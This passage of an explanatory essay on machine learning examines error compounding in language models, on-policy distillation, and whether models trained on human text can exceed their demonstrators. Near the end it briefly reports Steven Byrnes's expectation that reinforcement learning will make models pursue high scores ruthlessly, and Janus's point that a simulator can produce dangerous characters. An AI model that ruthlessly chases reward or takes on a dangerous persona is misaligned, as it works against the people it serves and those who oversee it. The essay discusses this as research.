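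In the main comparison, where Becker and colleagues removed unknown claims from the original data, the share of supported claims in the biographies rose from 36% to 56%, but their number fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Some of the gain came from the model declining to write about obscure people. The three-way test covers only one model and one dataset, and the answers with more known claims were somewhat longer.

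A stronger model can also be the better-informed demonstrator. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a student model may learn its teacher's style and confidence but not its accuracy.

### LeCun's argument that long answers must fail

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then at Meta and New York University, turned compounding errors into an argument against the whole design of language models. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, supposed that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

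$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, this is 0.37 for 100 tokens and 0.00004, or about one in 23,000, for 1,000 tokens. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The algebra is right. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists the assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent of each other, and no error can be undone. Changing the last one is enough to change the outcome. Let a model that has gone wrong get back on track with probability $r$ at each token. Over a long text, the chance of being on track at any given moment then settles at

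$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$ that is 0.91, at 100 tokens and at 1,000 alike. (The learner that kept copying its last symbol, in Kääriäinen's example, is the case $r = e$, and it ends up wrong half the time.)

LeCun could reply that $e$ counts only fatal errors, after which no correct continuation exists, so recovery is impossible by definition. But $e$ then excludes mistakes that the model later corrects, so it may be far lower than the rate of ordinary mistakes, and there is little reason to expect it to be the same at every token. If five tokens in an answer each carry a 10% risk of a fatal error and the rest carry none, the answer is correct 59% of the time, whether it is 1,000 tokens long or 10,000.

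Miranda proposes measuring which picture fits real models but reports no results. The long tasks that models now complete are indirect evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If such a task took the model a million tokens, LeCun's formula would require a fatal error rate below one in 1.4 million tokens for an even chance of success. At $e = 0.01$, the chance of success would be less than $10^{-4000}$.

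So either fatal errors are extremely rare or the model corrects most of its mistakes. An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in task length mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This refutes the claim that generating text token by token makes long answers bound to fail, but it doesn't show that cloning alone is enough, since these models were also trained with reinforcement learning.

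Models have a weaker record on tasks where nothing signals an error. Faisal reports that METR asked models to design evaluations for its research and that its staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. The difference could be that a model designing research has no equivalent of failed tests to show it where it went wrong. But METR has few tasks of this kind, and they may be hard for other reasons.

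### When the model cannot represent its source

Rohatgi and colleagues find that whether errors grow with length depends on misspecification, meaning that no model in the available class $\Pi$ matches the source of the text exactly. If some model does match, the result of Foster and colleagues still holds. With log loss and the same parameters at every position, the error shrinks as training texts are added and does not depend on their length. The error here is the Hellinger distance $D_H$, which measures how much the distribution of texts from the trained model $\hat\pi$ differs from that of the source $\pi^*$. On any score between 0 and 1, such as whether a piece of code runs, the model's average falls short of the source's by at most $D_H$.

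A toy example shows what changes when no model in the class can match the source. The source produces texts of 1,000 tokens. In 999 texts out of 1,000 every token is A, and in the remaining one every token is B. The learner has no memory, so it can only choose a single probability of writing B at each step. Minimizing log loss sets that probability to 0.001, the overall share of B in the data. As a result, 63% of the trained model's texts mix A and B, which the source never does.

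A model that always wrote A would be right except for the one odd text in a thousand. Training with log loss doesn't select this model, because its loss on that text would be infinite. Even a model that gave B a one-in-a-million chance would have a higher average loss per text than the trained model, 13.8 against 7.9. Yet the squared Hellinger distance from the source is about 0.001 for the model that always writes A and 0.79 for the trained model. LeCun's formula describes this learner exactly, with $e = 0.001$, but the learner fails because it has no memory. A learner that could see the previous token would fit the source perfectly.

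Rohatgi and colleagues measure the damage by an approximation factor $C$:

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le C \cdot \min_{\pi\in\Pi} D_H^2(\pi, \pi^*) + \text{an error that shrinks with more data}$$

In the toy case, $C$ is close to 800. More generally, they prove that with log loss $C$ can grow in proportion to the length of the text, however much data there is. For any method that minimizes a sum of per-token losses, not only log loss, there are cases in which $C$ grows at least linearly with length.

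That theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it relies on a construction that gives the model separate parameters for each position, which real language models do not have. The best available model in that construction is also almost perfect, with a squared distance of $2^{-T}$ for texts of $T$ tokens, so even an error a thousand times larger would be tiny. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a stronger example as an open problem.

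They also show that a method that compares whole texts can keep $C$ constant, but it is impractical to compute. They prove that, for a simple class of models and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm comes close to matching it. Real models can be misspecified, as when a network of limited size has to represent everything on the internet, or a small student has to represent a much larger teacher.

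### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation applies a DAgger-style remedy to language models by having another model correct the trained model's mistakes. Having people write the corrections seems impractical. The LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* describes interspersing every physics book with a model's own continuations and having people correct the mistakes, which would produce a dataset many times larger than the internet.

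The student writes a response to a prompt. The teacher then computes, in a single pass, the probability it would have given to each token the student wrote. In Thinking Machines Lab's version, the penalty for a token $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \log \pi_T(a \mid s)$$

If both models give the token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is zero. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is 3.9. Training then makes heavily penalized tokens less likely, and the student generates new text.

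Thinking Machines Lab names DAgger as an inspiration for its method. In both, the learner's own actions determine which states it reaches, and a demonstrator or teacher gives feedback in each one. But DAgger's demonstrator supplies the right action, whereas the lab's teacher only scores the student's. DAgger also keeps all its earlier data, while the lab's student trains on new responses.

One of the company's examples concerns ice cubes in a frying pan. The student treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began each error but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text. This helps locate the source of a mistake, but once the student has made one, a teacher that predicts the next token may assign high probability to tokens that continue it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for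 Large Language Models* (2026) warns that teachers can become unreliable in such states.

*Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that scoring single tokens never shows the student a complete correction. Its teacher instead takes over from a state the student has reached and writes a whole step, much as a person takes over from a failing robot. On ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, this raised the success rate by 13.4 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) brings on-policy distillation closer to pretraining by having the student continue passages from the training corpus and the teacher score the continuations.

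Thinking Machines Lab started with a fine-tuned model that scored 60% on AIME'24 and raised its score to 70% through on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates by extrapolation that ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts in total and 9 to 30 times as much compute, but it did not run that training. The two methods also used different teachers, with fine-tuning data from QwQ-32B and distillation scores from Qwen3-8B.

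In a more controlled comparison, *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) found almost no difference. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students on medical, scientific and arithmetic problems, varying only who wrote the training text. The best average accuracy was 72% with student-written text and 73% with teacher-written text.

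The choice of loss mattered more. With the divergence used in full distillation, which penalizes the student for missing what the teacher might write, accuracy stayed between 71% and 73% regardless of who wrote the text. With the reverse divergence, which penalizes the student for writing what the teacher would not, accuracy ranged from 35% to 72% and depended heavily on the learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab uses the reverse divergence, and Piskorz and colleagues found that it does work better on the student's own text.

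Their result does not quite show that ordinary fine-tuning is as good, because even the students trained on the teacher's text received the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Training on text written by the student also had one consistent benefit. It improved performance on versions of the arithmetic task harder than those in training, though this advantage did not reliably last through a later round of reinforcement learning.

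## Can a model trained on human text exceed the people who wrote it?

In distillation, the demonstrator is usually a stronger model. In pretraining, most of the demonstrators are people, which suggests a ceiling:

1. Pretraining makes a model imitate people.
2. An imitator cannot exceed those it imitates.
3. So pretraining alone cannot take a model beyond human level.

If the argument is sound, more text and larger networks alone will never produce a superhuman system. The first premise also matters to alignment researchers because a model that works by imitating people may share their habits and motives, while one that predicts people in some other way may not.

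### Predicting a writer and imitating one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the first premise because text can be harder to predict than to write. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the list could pick 83 and 97 and multiply them to get 8051. A model that has read "8051" and must predict "83" has to factor the number. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, factoring their product is so much harder than multiplying them that common encryption methods depend on the difference. Yudkowsky also gave the example of a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a short code that a computer can easily calculate from a text but cannot feasibly turn back into that text.

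Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to write, though to a lesser degree. A scientist learns the results by running an experiment, but a model has to predict them from the earlier pages of the paper. A good predictor must also anticipate people's mistakes. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors that person will make, and who can perform them without being prone to them herself.

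Log loss can keep falling past human level, because any ability that makes the next token easier to predict lowers it, whether or not a human has that ability. Models passed people at next-token prediction some time ago. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that mainstream models have become much more accurate than humans at predicting the next word, and names two advantages: they remember more of what they read in training, and more of the text immediately before the word. Models have therefore learned a superhuman skill from human text, though remembering more is very different from having better ideas.

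Yudkowsky also wrote that GPTs train on a harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that the best possible score on a task is a poor guide to what a limited system will learn from it. For example, trying to predict lottery numbers doesn't show that a person has superhuman powers. A model with limited computing power will learn whatever improves its predictions most for the computation required. Predicting a person's systematic errors may take the least computation if the model reproduces the faulty reasoning behind them, which is a form of imitation. The model mostly won't learn to predict random errors.

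Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, made a similar point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A policy that wins a third of its games has not broken it, so the difficulty of perfect play is not evidence of how intelligent that policy is.

Yudkowsky later explained in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that he was answering people who thought training could not push a model to learn anything that the people who wrote its training text could not do. Kulveit and Christiano agree with him on that point. The factoring example refutes the claim that the training objective stops rewarding improvement at human level, but it doesn't show how far any actual model will get.

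One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that the title makes a claim about the trained model, while the argument concerns only the training task. Christiano proposed investigating the model itself by having it predict how a news story will turn out, then having it write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the same story. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, since models also pick up patterns in the news that people never put into words.

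In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling language models simulators. On this view, a language model resembles a law of physics, which determines how any situation develops without favoring an outcome. The characters in the text may have goals, and the same model can continue a story about a saint or a murderer. Janus considered "behavior cloning" a poor label because it suggests a single demonstrator whose skill limits the learner's. "Simulators" points out that the distinction between simulator and character matters for safety, because a harmless simulator could still produce a dangerous character, particularly if further training fixes the model in one role.

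Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, nevertheless calls pretraining imitation, because a language model's predictions about people become its own behavior when it runs. A weather forecaster who predicts rain does not make it rain, but a language model that predicts the words "so I'm going to put on my coat" after "I'm cold" writes them. If the model controls a robot or a computer, those words can become actions. This is imitation in the sense that matters for behavioral cloning, and it is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about the objective, since the actress also imitates someone when she goes on stage.

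### How a copy can beat every original

The second premise is true if, as *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) assumes, all the demonstrators act equally often in the same states and the learner fits the data perfectly. The trained policy is then the plain average of the demonstrators' policies, so its expected reward in any state is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest of them. A model that reproduces its data exactly then never beats its best demonstrator.

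But users need not sample from a model exactly as training left it. Most systems have a temperature setting $\tau$, which changes each probability $p(a \mid s)$ to

$$p_\tau(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a \mid s)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b \mid s)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model always picks its most probable action.

Suppose three chess players each face the same three positions. Each player chooses the best move in two positions and blunders in the third, which is different for each player. In every position, two of the three players choose the best move, so a model trained on their moves gives it a probability of 2/3. At $\tau = 1$ the model is right two-thirds of the time, the same as each player. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is right 80% of the time, and near zero it is almost always right, because lowering the temperature turns the average into a majority vote.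 If all three players had made the same blunder in the same position, the model would always make it too.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on real chess. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on text records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them a board or the rules. One model learned only from games by players rated up to 1000, and another from games by players rated up to 1300. At a temperature of 0.001, both played at around 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should win more than 90% of the points against one rated 1000.

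Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, sampling at low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and that different players blunder in different positions.

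A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity. In common positions, the stronger players' moves varied less, so taking a vote among them would correct less. Alternatively, a network this small, playing without being given the board position, may be limited to about 1500. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

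Removing errors in this way is useful but limited. A commenter called titotal had objected to Yudkowsky that a model trained on human games would learn to play human chess, and that a dedicated chess program would beat it easily. The results here are consistent with that objection. Even at low temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 had an estimated 40% chance of winning against one of the weakest settings of the chess program Stockfish. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach.

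A model can also benefit when people write mostly about what they know best. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this skill selection. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's, and each writes 90% of the text in their own field. A model that copies this text exactly will be right 86% of the time in both fields ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5$), while each person averages 70% across the two. The model beats both people at ordinary temperature because they write about different distributions of states, whereas the proof about averages assumed that all demonstrators share the same one. This is the simplest reason a chatbot knows more subjects than anyone who contributed to its training data.

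Abreu and colleagues tested selection with a network of invented facts and simulated experts. With enough experts, a model reached nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts. Accuracy was higher when the experts kept more closely to subjects they knew.

They then asked for facts that no expert knew. One expert might know which town a person was born in, and another which river runs through that town, but neither could name the river at the person's birthplace. A model trained on the separate facts, plus 80,000 combined facts that single experts did know, answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that guesses from simple statistics. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it answered more than 60% correctly. At least one expert knew each written step, so only the combination was new.

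Tom Shlomi, another commenter on Yudkowsky's post, described a further route. Texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If game records start with the result, a user can write "White wins" and let the model continue. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a move becomes

$$P(a \mid s, \text{win}) \propto P(a \mid s)\,P(\text{win} \mid s, a)$$

Suppose 90% of players with White choose a common move and win 40% of those games, while 10% choose a rare move and win 80%. If a game record begins with "White wins", the probability of the rare move rises from 10% to 18%. A majority vote would never choose it. In Zhang and colleagues' records, the result came last, so this effect did not contribute to their findings. The effect depends on somebody having tried the better move, or on the model having learned enough about chess to judge a move nobody tried.

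The second premise is therefore false as a general rule, but it remains unclear whether a model can acquire an ability that none of its demonstrators had. Abreu and colleagues call this "skill discovery" and say their framework does not cover it.

### Learning with fixed weights

People make discoveries partly by learning as they work. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that imitation learning cannot pass this ability on. His example is a deep Q-network, a reinforcement learning program that starts with random weights and learns an Atari game over a million steps. Suppose a transformer trains on a complete record of those steps until it predicts the program's moves at every stage, and its developers then freeze its weights, as they do with a finished language model. By Byrnes's argument, the transformer would not go on improving as the original program would, or find strategies that the record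 did not contain.

Byrnes thinks not, because the Q-network improved by changing its weights. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its input. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could work out the Q-network's learning rule and run it, but Byrnes considers this hopeless for a real transformer, except over short stretches. By the same reasoning, a model could imitate someone who has just spent a month on a new branch of mathematics, but not the years-long process of creating one.

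Byrnes illustrates the limit with a thought experiment. A language model is trained on text from which every trace of linear algebra has been removed. It is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context, the text it can read while answering, and asked to solve hard problems and extend the theory. Byrnes predicts that it would fail because each concept in the subject builds on others. For example, a reader who does not understand matrices cannot make sense of eigenvectors. A transformer has a fixed number of layers to make sense of the books before it writes each token, and it starts again for the next one. A human student's understanding would grow over weeks of study, so that pages that were baffling at first became readable.

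In the discussion, one commenter replied that writing removes the limit on the number of steps. A model can work out one idea, write an explanation suited to itself, and start the next idea from that explanation. Reinforcement learning could train it to write better notes. Byrnes answered that such notes are no different from a textbook, so if no textbook could explain eigenvectors to the model within a single pass, its own notes couldn't either.

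That answer requires the model to do a lot in a single pass, but before each token it needs to understand only enough of the subject to write something useful next, and good notes reduce how much that is. However, nobody has tested whether a model could write such notes about a truly unfamiliar field.

Another commenter found slight evidence against an absolute limit by training a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to imitate a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best. The training runs lasted 50 steps, but the network kept learning until step 100. Learning about slot machines requires little more than a running tally for each one, so we can infer little from this result about learning a science.

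The obstacle is also less specific to imitation than Byrnes's framing suggests. A transformer trained entirely by reinforcement learning would face it too once its weights were frozen. Developers can avoid it by updating the weights through training on the model's new discoveries. Byrnes replies that the learning would then come from the weight updates. He does not claim that language models can never become superintelligent.

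### Proofs by models that also had reinforcement learning

Today's models have proved theorems that no human had proved. One recent result concerns the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points in the plane.

This result goes beyond removing errors from human work, because there were no human proofs to choose among. It does not refute the ceiling argument, which concerns pretraining alone. Developers also train such models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and this training can reward steps that no demonstrator ever took. The result also does not settle the dispute over continual learning. Byrnes, referring mainly to this example, says that mathematicians can follow such results using concepts they already have or can learn from existing textbooks. A new proof may still belong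 to an existing field, and producing one is a smaller step than creating a new field such as linear algebra.

In another 2026 post, Byrnes argues that models still get most of their ability from imitation. Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, while reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers often gives a single reward for an attempt thousands of tokens long. He suggests that even if reinforcement learning took half of the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also points out that models still reason in mostly readable language, which suggests that imitation still dominates, since rewarding correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

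His third argument rests on experiments by Yue and colleagues from 2025. When a model trained by reinforcement learning could solve a problem, the same model without that training could usually solve it too, given up to about a thousand attempts. Byrnes turns this into a made-up calculation. Say that a random network has a $10^{-100}$ chance of solving a problem, that pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, and that reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Measured in doublings, the two contributions are

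$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-100}} \approx 322 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log_2\frac{0.9}{10^{-3}} \approx 10$$

The arithmetic is correct, but the measure favors whichever training comes first, because a random network can do almost nothing. Byrnes agrees that the last ten doublings turn a useless system into a useful one. The practical effect is larger on long problems. If a proof needs 20 correct steps in a row and the pretrained model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in $10^{20}$ attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The pretrained model could already produce each step, but without reinforcement learning nobody would ever have seen the whole proof.

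Commenters raised the related objection that some information matters more than other information. Pretraining stores an enormous number of facts, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. Reinforcement learning may change a few general habits, such as when to abandon an approach or check a result, and those habits affect everything the model does. Changes to its goals could have equally broad effects. Byrnes himself expects reinforcement learning to make models pursue high scores ruthlessly and to dilute the human-like tendencies they get from imitation. The small share of information that comes from reinforcement learning could therefore have a large effect on safety.

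Byrnes acknowledges that the experiments behind his estimate are also dated. They used open models well behind the current best, and researchers at Nvidia have reported tasks on which a model succeeded after long reinforcement learning but failed in every attempt without it. Byrnes suspects that these were long tasks of the 20-step kind, where the chance of success without reinforcement learning is too small to detect. A more informative test would give a leading 2026 model, before any reinforcement learning, thousands of attempts at the steps of a proof recently produced by AI. If the model found each step at least occasionally, pretraining would have supplied the ideas, and reinforcement learning would have made the model reliable enough to combine them.
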